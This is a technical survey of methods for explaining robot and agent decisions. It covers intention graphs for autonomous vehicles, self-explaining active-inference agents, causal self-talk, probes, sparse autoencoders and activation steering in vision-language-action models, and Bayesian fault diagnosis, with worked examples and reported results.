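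The analyst then proposes desires. A desire d consists of a set of situations S_d and the actions that would fulfil it there. For the desire to let a pedestrian cross, the situations are those with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the actions are braking and stopping. The intention I_d(s) is the probability that the agent, starting from situation s, will reach a situation in S_d and take an action that fulfils d there. The program multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in fulfilment, then adds the products.

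Suppose the delivery robot meets someone at a door in 70% of its recorded trips from the junction, and stops for them in 90% of those cases. If it has no other chance to stop for anyone, the value of its intention at the junction to let people through is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The analyst attributes an intention when this value reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from a vehicle in city traffic. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds. They described every situation by eleven features, including speed, position in the lane and whether a stop sign was near, and defined safe desires, such as keeping in lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring pedestrians.

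With a threshold of 0.5, an analyst could attribute at least one intention to the vehicle 75.7% of the time, and the vehicle went on to fulfil an attributed intention with probability 92.0%. The threshold guarantees that the second figure is at least 50%. That figure measures whether the vehicle's behaviour follows a regular pattern. It does not test the explanations, because a regular pattern can have a cause quite different from the desire the analyst had in mind.

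The results also depend heavily on how the intentions are defined. In daytime scenes, the vehicle had an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.6% of the time and to stop or brake for one only 2.6% of the time. These figures are less alarming than they look because "ignoring" covers any action other than braking or stopping while the vehicle drives near a sign, so a car that is about to brake counts as ignoring it. Neither intention appeared at night. Montese and colleagues suggest weak night vision, errors in the labels or night routes without stop signs as possible reasons, but the graph can't be used to distinguish between them.

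The program can give a poor explanation when the list of desires leaves out the one behind an action. In one scene, the vehicle is changing lanes and brakes almost to a halt when another car cuts in without signalling. The program explains the braking as furthering a lane change to the left, because braking has a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The researchers think the vehicle was probably avoiding a collision, a desire they had not defined. Reporting "no known reason" for such tiny effects would have been less misleading.

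In the same scene, the computed intention to change lanes appeared later than the actual manoeuvre, and the researchers traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the map. Policy graphs may be more useful for finding oddities like this than for telling a passenger why the car braked. Montese and colleagues have not yet tested their explanations on users.

Another problem, identified by Montese (2026) in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, is that the intention value mixes what the agent chooses with what its surroundings allow. A less considerate delivery robot would also score 0.63 if it met someone on 90% of trips and stopped only 70% of the time. Montese addresses this by computing a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. This is 0.7 for the original robot and 0.9 for the less considerate one, so the original robot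 comes much closer to its maximum.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines intention so that, for an agent with perfect information, behaviour is evidence of an intention only if no other policy would be more likely to reach the intended states. By that standard, neither delivery robot intends to let people through, since each could stop more often. The test is sensible for a well-engineered planner, but it would rule out intentions in most robots that learn by trial and error.

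### An agent that explains its own moves

Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, argue that a robot explaining its own actions has to infer the reasons that best fit what it did, much as an outside observer would. They simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze like the one Wilson and colleagues used, with a reward in the left or right arm and a cue in the third.

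The agent's generative model has two levels. The fast level tracks the agent's location, the side the reward is on and the words of a sentence. The slow level tracks the stage of the task (solving the maze, listening or answering) along with the first move, the second move, the reward's location and which move the question is about. A run goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with equal belief in left and right. It scores its plans by expected free energy and goes to the cue, because that will reduce its uncertainty.
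2. The cue indicates the right arm. The agent goes there and finds the reward.
3. The slow level infers both moves and the reward's location from the beliefs at the fast level, and carries them forward.
4. The agent hears a request to explain its first or second move, and infers which one from the words.
5. The slow level predicts which words belong in the gaps of a sentence beginning with "I", and the agent speaks them.

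Asked about its first move, the agent answers that it did not know where the reward was, so it explored by going to the cue. Asked about its second, it answers that it knew the reward was on the right and went to get it. Both answers match the beliefs the agent held when it moved, which the researchers can check by plotting those beliefs.

While listening and answering, the agent ignores what it currently sees of the maze. Its beliefs about its location then retrace its earlier route, even though it stays still. It also treats its own speech as evidence, so after hearing itself say that the reward was on the right, it becomes more confident of this despite having seen nothing new.

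In the last simulation, Parr and Pezzulo ask the agent to explain its behaviour without first putting it in the maze. The agent has done nothing, but its model assumes that it has, and none of its possible sentences means "I don't know". It answers twice. It first says that it did not know where the reward was and went straight to it on the left. This makes little sense, because in its model going straight to the reward is a sign of having known where it was. The second time, having heard its first answer, it gives a more coherent account, in which it guessed wrong about where the reward was. This account is just as false as the first, so a robot whose story becomes more consistent under questioning is not necessarily getting closer to the truth.

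### Is insight only constrained confabulation?

Parr and Pezzulo conclude that "insight is confabulation", constrained to varying degrees by data. They compare this to the idea that perception is constrained hallucination. They also cite the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that people interpret their own behaviour much as they interpret other people's. Parr and Manohar (2025) reused the phrase in a commentary titled *Constrained confabulation*.

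The simulations support part of this, since the same machinery produced the true answers and the invented ones, and the two could not be told apart by their wording. But if confabulation means an account that misses the real cause, the agent that solved the maze did not confabulate. It based its answers on beliefs it had kept from making the moves, which an outside observer would not have had. The practical question for a robot is therefore how strongly its records constrain its answers. A saved snapshot of its needs and strategy, like the one Pepper kept, constrains them more than a memory rebuilt from a few summary variables.

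A robot that could answer "I don't know" would also avoid many invented reasons. Parr and Pezzulo propose adding this answer but warn that it is not straightforward, since people are poor judges of what they know about their own performance. Part of the problem is easier for a robot, because it can check whether a log entry exists for the action.

In *The active construction of past episodes*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026) damage a similar agent in different ways to imitate disorders of human memory. On its way home, this agent reaches a fork and goes back to check a signpost before turning right. The question is why it made its first move.

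- If the link between its memory and its words is weak, it replays the walk correctly but gives the right answer to a question about its second move.
- If its memory fades between episodes, it answers that it did not know home was to the right, so it checked by going right. By then it has also lost track of the question.
- If it can't shut out its current view, its replay of the walk goes wrong but its words are largely unaffected.

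An engineer who heard only the answers could easily blame the wrong part. In the first case, the decision and the memory of it were both sound, but the error occurred when the memory was turned into speech. In the third, the recollection was faulty, but the engineer would not notice because the answer was good.

All of this comes from small simulations whose designers wrote the model by hand, including the sentences the agent could say. Parr and Pezzulo also acknowledge that the policy in their model does not cause the spoken explanation in the sense of Pearl's interventions. The two are linked because both depend on the slow level. An explanation produced this way can be accurate, but the agent could have acted the same way without giving it.

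### Reports that the agent has to use

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) try to close that gap by training an agent to depend on its own reports. They begin with five requirements for a method of explanation:

- Grounded: it uses terms that mean something to people.
- Flexible: it can produce explanations in different forms, such as categories or sentences.
- Minimally interfering: it does little harm to the agent's training or performance.
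- Scalable: it works on networks of any size without much extra human labour.
- Faithful: it describes the agent accurately, ideally as a causal model that people can test by intervening.

A common approach is to train a decoder, a small network that translates the agent's memory into readable terms. This meets the first four requirements but not the last, because a decoder can show that the memory contains some information but not that the agent uses it. Feeding the decoder's output back to the agent as an extra input does not solve this, because the agent already has the same information in its memory and can ignore the extra input.

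Causal self-talk trains the agent to use its own report. During training, the method sometimes replaces the agent's memory with an earlier version but keeps the current report, so the agent has to rely on the report to find out what it has learned since. One version of the method rewards the agent for doing the task well after such a reset. Another trains it to act as it would have with its memory intact, and a third trains it to reconstruct that memory.

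Roy and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D house with a room in the middle and four around it. Each outer room contains an identical duck with a nonsense name such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent can read only by entering the room. The agent earns a reward for touching the duck it has been told to collect. The ducks usually keep their names from one trial to the next, but 10% of the time the names are shuffled, so the agent has to remember where each duck is and update its beliefs. The agent reports which room it believes each duck is in.

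The researchers measured faithfulness in two ways. Correlational faithfulness is how well the agent's next destination matches its report. To measure causal faithfulness, they replaced the report with one that placed the requested duck in a random room, and checked whether the agent went to that room.

Ordinary decoders did about as well as causal self-talk on the first measure. On the second, they had no meaningful effect, and feeding their output back to the agent raised the score only slightly above chance. All three versions of causal self-talk raised it substantially. Every agent earned similar rewards on the task. Checking only whether reports matched behaviour would not have revealed the difference between ordinary decoders and causal self-talk.

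The effect was weaker when the reports were sentences instead of categories. Training by reward still worked best, imitation worked moderately well, and attempts at memory reconstruction failed. People could also steer the agent through its reports by inserting the ducks' true locations at the start of a trial.

To insert a report effectively, Roy and colleagues also had to reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode. The experiment therefore shows that a report can direct the agent when it has little other information, but not how much the agent relies on the report when its memory is intact, which is the normal situation and the one a user would ask about. The reports also cover only beliefs about the ducks, and Roy and colleagues note that a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might need the agent's goals and plans as well.

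### What later work has added

Researchers have since run similar tests on robots that write out their reasoning before they act, with results that at first seem contradictory. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a test of DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model, in simulated tasks where only the instruction reveals the goal. The researchers corrupted the instruction, which lowered the success rate. They then replaced the model's written reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the correct instruction, which recovered 47.8 percentage points of the loss.

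Karnik and colleagues studied the same model and found no clear benefit from correcting its reasoning. Removing the reasoning text changed the model's actions in 18.6% of comparisons, and replacing it with gibberish changed them in 22.2%, but editing its content did not reliably change the actions as intended.

The two findings are consistent if the model uses its reasoning mainly when the information is missing elsewhere. When the instruction was corrupted, the correct goal appeared only in the reasoning text. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the model did not need the text. The agent in the duck experiment needed its reasoning text when its memory had been wiped, but may not need it the rest of the time.

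Making a robot's actions depend on its reports can also hurt performance. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning strongly influences decisions when the action depends on it, and that it can make stronger models perform worse. A robot that has to base its action on a sentence may lose detail that was in the image. Faithfulness is therefore in tension with Roy and colleagues' requirement of minimal interference, although their own agents performed no worse on an easy task.

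Foutter and colleagues train for faithfulness more directly. They first compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after further training to reduce its steering and speed errors. The driving often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic to check whether the scene, the stated reasons and the movement agree, and rewarded a driving model when they did. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than with training that checks only whether reasoning matches action, and 18% higher than with training on driving error alone. In edited scenes with rare events, it was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading model. The edited scenes are the more convincing test, because reasoning can be consistent without being faithful.

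A report can also be trustworthy when it plays no part in causing the action, if the same internal state produces both. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests for this in language models rather than robots. It trains a model to make choices that follow a hidden set of preferences, then compares the preferences the model reports with those its choices reveal. Early in training, the model's choices already matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report on itself. Reports and choices can agree by coincidence, so the paper also proposes checking whether the same components inside the network produce both.

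## Reading the hidden layers of learned robot policies

An engineer can try to work out what the numbers inside a robot's network represent, instead of training the robot to report on itself. Much recent work on interpreting these numbers focuses on vision-language-action (VLA) models.

### From an image to a movement

OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, goes through the same steps each time it moves a robot:

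1. It cuts the camera image into patches and the instruction into tokens (words or parts of words), and converts each into a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. It passes the vectors through 32 layers of a language model. In each layer, attention lets the vectors draw information from one another, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately.
3. It outputs seven action tokens, which set the hand's movement along three axes, its rotation about three axes, and the gripper. Each token selects one of 256 values.
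4. The robot makes this small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

Another widely studied model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, also passes the image and instruction through a language model, but a second network, called the action expert, produces the movement. The action expert draws on the language model at every layer and refines random numbers into a short sequence of smooth movements.

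The activations after each layer are the robot's internal state. They have no labels because training a VLA model to imitate recorded movements doesn't specify what the activations should represent. Researchers usually assume that the network represents a property such as "gripper closed" as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations, and that each activation helps represent several properties. If so, examining activations one at a time would reveal little.

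### Probes

Most probes are linear, so they estimate a property from the activations as ŷ = w · x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To train a probe, a researcher records activations during runs in which the property's true value is known, fits w and b, and tests it on other runs.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, had OpenVLA carry out ten simulated tasks that each involved moving a black bowl to a plate. They collected five successful runs per task. Their software labelled every moment with 224 statements about objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and 12 about the action, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl. They trained one probe for objects and one for actions at each of 33 points in the network (before the first layer and after each of the 32 layers).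 They tested the probes on whole runs kept out of training, and dropped any statement that was almost always true or false.

Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers for both kinds of statement. Lu and colleagues had expected information about objects in the early layers and information about actions in the later ones, but they did not find this order. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible reason. It reports traces of the action tokens in every layer of OpenVLA, with the most in the last. The model seems to process information about the movement from the start instead of first representing the scene.

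An accuracy of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds because Lu and colleagues did not balance the true and false cases. If a statement is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95% of the time. The ten tasks also used the same objects in nearly the same places, so the probes may not work in a different kitchen.

Lu and colleagues connected their best probes to DIARC, a system that reasons with symbols. While OpenVLA moves the arm, DIARC receives statements such as "the bowl is grasped". It could use them to detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in the drawer. A user can also scroll back through a finished run and see when each statement changed. This gives a VLA model something like the readable beliefs of the Baxter robot, but the Baxter used its beliefs to choose its actions.

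Probes can also read quantities. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained probes on four VLA models and measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the position of the robot's hand and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation, but much lower for the next movements in the recordings. Some of these models receive the robot's position readings as input, so the probes were partly recovering information the models had just been given.

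In an earlier abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues reported that action information was hard to read from OpenVLA and easy to read from π0.5. The full study instead found that both types of architecture contain such information, and that the difference between simulated and real recordings is larger than any difference between the architectures.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of properties. It is a network that learns to rewrite activations x as a set of features z, most of them zero, and to rebuild the activations from those features:

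z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x))

x̂ = W_dec z

TopK sets all but the k largest values to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative ones. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something that recurs. A person then tries to label a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active.

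In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA. In one layer of π0.5, 100 of 2,048 features could be active at a time. They examined 120 randomly chosen features and found a recognisable meaning for 95. One feature activates when the arm grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it switches on twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two.

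Most features were much narrower than this one. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many runs, and memorised if it is tied to a particular run or scene. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two training datasets and fitted a formula to each set. For LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, the formula was:

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

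Here o is how often the feature switches on in a run where it appears, c is the share of runs in which it appears, a is its average peak strength, and r is the fraction of the run that each burst lasts. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose two features each have a peak strength of 1. One appears in every run and switches on twice, for 10% of the run each time, which gives a probability of 0.87. The other appears in one run in a hundred and stays on for 90% of it, which gives 0.11.

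By this measure, 97.4% of the features in π0.5's language model were memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89.2% after training on DROID, a larger and more varied set of recordings from real robots. For OpenVLA, trained on part of LIBERO, the figure was 99.6%. Swann and colleagues conclude that varied data produces more general features. That is plausible, but the measure uses different formulas for LIBERO and DROID, which could explain part of the difference. The measure also misclassifies some general features that appear in few of the recorded runs.

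Memorised features can still help explain a decision. If a feature specific to one recorded scene is active while the robot works elsewhere, an engineer has reason to suspect that the model is repeating what it did in that scene.

### Choosing features by what the robot does

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, look for features that change when something happens in the task. Their method has four stages:

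1. Software selects keyframes from each run. These are the fewest points on the hand's path that still reproduce it closely when joined by straight lines.
2. It groups keyframes from the same task into events, such as a grasp or a release, using the camera image, the robot's position and gripper, and how far the run has progressed. It keeps only events that occur in at least half the runs.
3. It scores every feature on whether its activation spikes, rises or falls at those events.
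4. The researchers set the highest-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and let the robot attempt the task.

They compared these features with those most active over the whole task and with random features. The table gives success rates for one layer in each part of the two models.

| Where the feature is | No change | Event-based feature removed | Most active feature removed | Random feature removed |
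| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, language model | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, a feature's timing predicts its importance better than its strength does. In π0.5's language model, removing any single feature makes little difference, perhaps because several features carry the same information.

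Removing features had the largest effect in the action expert, but this result is the least informative. Removing almost any prominent feature stopped the robot from doing anything useful. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that these features represent particular events. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing a feature chosen for one task also did nearly the same damage to other tasks.

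The method can miss causes that don't change the hand's path. For example, if an object slips from the gripper and the arm continues as before, there may be no keyframe at that moment.

### Steering

Steering means changing the activations while the network runs in order to change what the robot does. Häon and colleagues steer through the feed-forward networks, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

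FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) w_i

The weights f_i(x) depend on the input, but the vectors w_i do not. Each vector is associated with certain words in the model's vocabulary, which suggest what the vector represents. The researchers selected groups of 10 or 20 vectors associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their weights at a fixed value during the task.

In ten simulated tasks, OpenVLA moved the robot's hand 27.7% further on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. Vectors for "up" had about 14 times as much effect when the researchers used all the layers as when they used only the early ones.

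Häon and colleagues also steered a model related to π0.5 on a UR5, an industrial arm. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" had little effect. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. For the speed test, they calculated the steered movements at each step but had the arm carry out the unsteered ones. That test therefore shows that steering changed the model's output, but not how the arm would have behaved if it had followed that output.

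A feature from a sparse autoencoder can be used in the same way. Swann and colleagues labelled one feature "pre-grasp alignment" because it was active when the hand was above an object. When they increased it, the robot moved to the object and hovered without picking it up. Increasing a feature for transport made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one case it pushed the basket out of the way. Each feature had the same effect in three tasks, which is good support for the labels.

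Buurmeijer and colleagues combine steering with a probe. At each step, the probe estimates some quantity from the activations. If the estimate is outside the range the user wants, the controller makes the smallest change that brings it back to the nearest limit:

u = (limit − estimate) × w / ‖w‖²

Suppose a layer has only two activations, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 2, and the probe estimates how high the robot will lift an object, in metres, as 0.03x₁ + 0.04x₂. The estimate is 0.14 metres. If the user wants at least 0.20 metres, the controller adds 0.72 to the first activation and 0.96 to the second, which raises the estimate to 0.20. If the estimate is already in range, the controller leaves the activations unchanged.

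The researchers tested this on π0.5 with several preferences. The table shows how often the robot followed each one, in 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 runs on a real arm for each of the others.

| Preference | No steering | Changed prompt | Method of Häon and colleagues | Probe-based steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
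| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The method needs labelled runs to train the probe, and its guarantee applies only to the probe's estimate. The robot still held the mug by the rim in about a quarter of the runs. Clipping the commanded movement also worked well for limiting lifting height, and it needs no access to the network.

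Steering is good evidence that a direction in the activations can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that it caused a particular decision. Typing "blocked" into the corridor robot's memory will make it take the detour, even if yesterday's detour was due to the lunchtime rule. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, amplifying a randomly chosen feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and all 30 attempts succeeded. That doesn't show that the feature was the reason for the original height.

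### Masking parts of the image

Another way to look for causes is to change the input. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly blur random patches of the camera image and record how far the predicted movement shifts each time. A patch's score is, in effect, the average squared shift over the images where it was blurred. Because other patches are blurred at the same time, even an irrelevant patch gets some score, so how the patches compare matters more than any single score.

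*Embodied Interpretability* then divides the image into the robot, the objects and surfaces the task requires, and everything else, such as wallpaper, reflections and unrelated objects. The nuisance mass ratio is the share of the most influential image patches that fall in the last group. If 30 of the 100 most influential patches are on the wall, the ratio is 0.3. According to the paper, robots that relied more on irrelevant details succeeded less often in new environments. An engineer could therefore treat a high ratio as a warning before moving a robot to a new building.

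This method compares predictions along recorded runs, which keeps one error from leading to another. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked images while the robot was carrying out the task. Replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's success by 76 percentage points on average and OpenVLA's by 48. Hiding the robot's own body lowered OpenVLA's success by 69 points. An explanation of OpenVLA's behavior that mentioned only the target object would leave out its heavy dependence on seeing the robot's body.

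### What the network encodes and what controls the action

Suppose a learned version of the delivery robot takes the detour at half past twelve, and a probe decodes "corridor blocked" from its activations. The reading may be correct, yet the network may have learned to detour whenever the light looks like midday. The network would then encode the blockage without using it to choose the detour. The ordinary decoders in Roy and colleagues' duck experiment showed the same gap between what a network encodes and what controls its actions.

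Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied this gap in five VLA models over more than 420,000 runs. Probes on the late layers classified the type of prompt a model had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. The researchers also compared the models' success with the correct instruction and with no instruction. The scene largely shows what to do in the "object" tasks but leaves several possibilities open in the "goal" tasks.

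| Model | Tasks | Correct instruction | No instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Object | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Goal | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | Object | 89.2% | 0.0% |

The instruction barely affects OpenVLA-OFT's behavior in the object tasks, although a probe can decode it from the model's internal states. OpenVLA-OFT does need the instruction when the scene is ambiguous, and SmolVLA fails without one even when the scene is clear. In an earlier abstract that covered fewer models, Grant and colleagues reported that models succeeded as often without a prompt as with the correct one. In the larger study, this depended on the task and the model. Even so, when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in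 29 of 30 runs.

An empty prompt is an unusual input, so a failure may show only that the model cannot handle it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a more natural test in *Encoded but Not in Control*, keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object that was also visible and within reach. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict what the camera will see.

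| Setting | Model | Went for the requested object | Went for the object in the original instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Probes on π0.5 and GR00T identified the requested object almost perfectly. They read the activations at the positions of the instruction's words, one of which names the object, so their success shows little more than that the activations preserved the name. A robot that built its explanation from such a probe could say it was fetching the requested barbecue sauce while picking up the tomato sauce.

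The models still responded to language. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success in the goal tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of tasks, ties behaviour to the scene. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations for the instruction clustered by the requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers clustered mainly by the scene. The researchers also estimated the instruction's share of the contribution to the action through attention, which was about 26% to 28% for π0.5 on LIBERO and only 1.7% on another benchmark, RoboTwin. They caution that none of this establishes a causal mechanism. The small share on RoboTwin does not mean the instruction had little effect there, since an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%.

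How much language seems to matter also depends on how the researcher removes it. In the object tasks, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time with an empty prompt, 64.9% with an unrelated sentence, and 98.0% when Shi and colleagues stopped the action expert from attending to the text. The text could still have mattered in the last case, because the language model had already mixed the instruction into the vectors for the image. In the goal tasks, blocking the expert's attention to the text left success at 96.5%, but blocking the earlier mixing cut it to 11.5%. Examining only the action expert would therefore have missed how the instruction reached the movement.

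### Replaying one task's activations in another

To find out what controls the movement, Grant and colleagues recorded activations from π0.5's action expert during one task. They then inserted them into the last two of the expert's 18 layers while the robot was looking at a different scene with a different instruction. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movements were closer to those of the recorded task in 99.6% of comparisons. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA, so the effect varies a good deal with the architecture.

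They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm, a UR10e. The arm performed the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the inserted activations, and did so only once in 48 runs with a random change of the same size. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 runs, sometimes closing its gripper on empty air.

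Grant and colleagues conclude that these activations encode a movement tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLA models often fail when objects move slightly. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is less so, because replaying the final layers is not very different from replaying the movement itself. The same robot also went to the displaced object when nobody intervened, so the policy could evidently use the new position before the last layers turned it into a movement.

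The instruction's influence appears elsewhere in the network. When no instruction was given, Grant and colleagues restored the right goal in four of the five VLA models by editing the language model's activations at the positions where the instruction would have been. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not restore it. Unlike a probe, these edits show that changing the encoded goal changes which task the robot carries out.

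### Testing a change in full task runs

Small errors can build up as a robot acts on them, so an intervention that looks harmless in one prediction can ruin a task. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in a middle layer of OpenVLA with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, which captured 99.9% of their variance. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to zero. Each of its action tokens selects one of 256 values, and a slight error can change which value is selected. In failed runs, the robot typically ended up hardly moving, so the camera kept returning the same image and the robot stayed stuck. Under the same procedure, π0.5, which produces continuous movements, had a success rate above 95%.

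A robot may fail because of how researchers write an autoencoder's output back into its network, rather than because the autoencoder removed something the robot needs. When Grant and colleagues used an autoencoder that averages over the action tokens, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 80% to 7%. The drop disappeared when they changed how they wrote the result back.

Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in π0.5, which normally succeeds 93.5% of the time on LIBERO's longer tasks. When they stopped its language model from mixing image and text, success fell to zero. When they also hid the text from the action expert, success rose to 71.5%. Removing more information cannot have restored what the first change took away, so the unmixed text was probably disrupting the action expert.

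An edit can also change a robot's behaviour without changing its success rate. The robot that lifted its bowl 6 cm higher still completed every task, so the change was visible only when researchers measured the height. To support a claim that a feature caused a behaviour, researchers therefore need to measure that behaviour as well as the outcome in full runs, and compare the edit with a random one of the same size.

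Such tests carry risks on a physical robot. Jin and colleagues found that a small change in edit strength can drop the success rate from normal to near zero, and that badly tuned edits can cause large, unstable arm movements. They tried their edits in simulation first and kept to a restricted range on the real arm.

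## Finding the cause of a fault or failed attempt

Editing a network tests a cause that a researcher already has in mind. After a failure, an engineer often has no such candidate. The arm closed on empty air or the parcel arrived late, and the reason could lie in a sensor, in the surroundings or in the network. Most methods of diagnosis follow the same procedure, although many stop after the first step:

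1. Detect a deviation from what the robot predicted, or from what happens in successful attempts.
2. List causes that could have produced it.
3. Test them against other sensors, a simulation or a further action.
4. Report the cause that fits best.

### A dirty lens in the corridor

Suppose the delivery robot's lens is dirty on 5% of trips, and that a dirty lens makes the camera return "blocked" whatever is in the corridor. A clean camera is right 90% of the time, as before, and returns "blocked" with probability 0.26. When the robot reads "blocked", the probability of a dirty lens becomes:

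(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.26) = 0.05 / 0.297 ≈ 0.17

The belief in a blockage is now 0.61 instead of 0.69, because the lens offers another explanation for the reading.

The robot then checks with a laser scanner, which is right 95% of the time and does not look through the lens. It returns "clear". To update its belief about the lens, the robot compares how probable the two readings are together in each case:

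Dirty lens: 0.05 × (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.0385

Clean lens: 0.95 × (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0808

The dirty lens accounts for 0.0385 of a total of 0.1193, or 0.32. The probability of a blockage falls to 0.08. The scanner doesn't measure the state of the lens, but it makes a blockage less likely, which makes it more likely that the "blocked" reading has some other cause.

A dirty lens is still not the best explanation. An ordinary misreading by a clean camera has a probability of 0.61, since such errors are common and dirty lenses are rare. The robot can separate the two by looking again. A "clear" reading would rule out the dirty lens, while another "blocked" makes it the most probable cause:

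| Evidence so far | Lens is dirty | Corridor is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Camera returns "blocked" | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Scanner returns "clear" | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Camera returns "blocked" again | 0.72 | 0.15 |

A robot whose model didn't include a dirty lens as a possible cause would treat the two camera readings as independent evidence. After the same three readings, it would put the probability of a blockage at 0.52, take the detour and give an obstacle as the reason. Omitting a possible fault from the model can therefore change the robot's decision as well as its explanation.

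### Faulty sensors in active inference

An active inference robot already computes the prediction errors needed for the first step of diagnosis. It predicts each sensor reading from its belief, and its free energy includes the squared errors, each multiplied by the sensor's precision. Precision is the inverse of the variance and sets how much weight the robot gives the sensor.

Lanillos and colleagues describe a fault-tolerant controller that uses these prediction errors. They simulated an arm with two joints, where encoders measure the joint angles and a camera views the hand. The controller computes a threshold for the errors while it runs. If a sensor's error crosses the threshold, the controller marks the sensor as faulty and sets its precision to zero, which removes it from the belief. The controller detected frozen encoders and a misaligned camera, and the arm still reached its goal.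 This required no extra monitoring signals or back-up controller.

Suppose a joint's encoder has frozen at 0.2 radians while the camera implies an angle of 0.5. If both sensors have the same precision and nothing else affects the robot's belief about the angle, the belief settles at 0.35, where the sum of the squared errors is smallest. Setting the encoder's precision to zero moves the belief to 0.5. The disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor has failed, because both readings are 0.15 from 0.35. To identify the faulty sensor, the robot also needs a prediction of how the joint should have moved.

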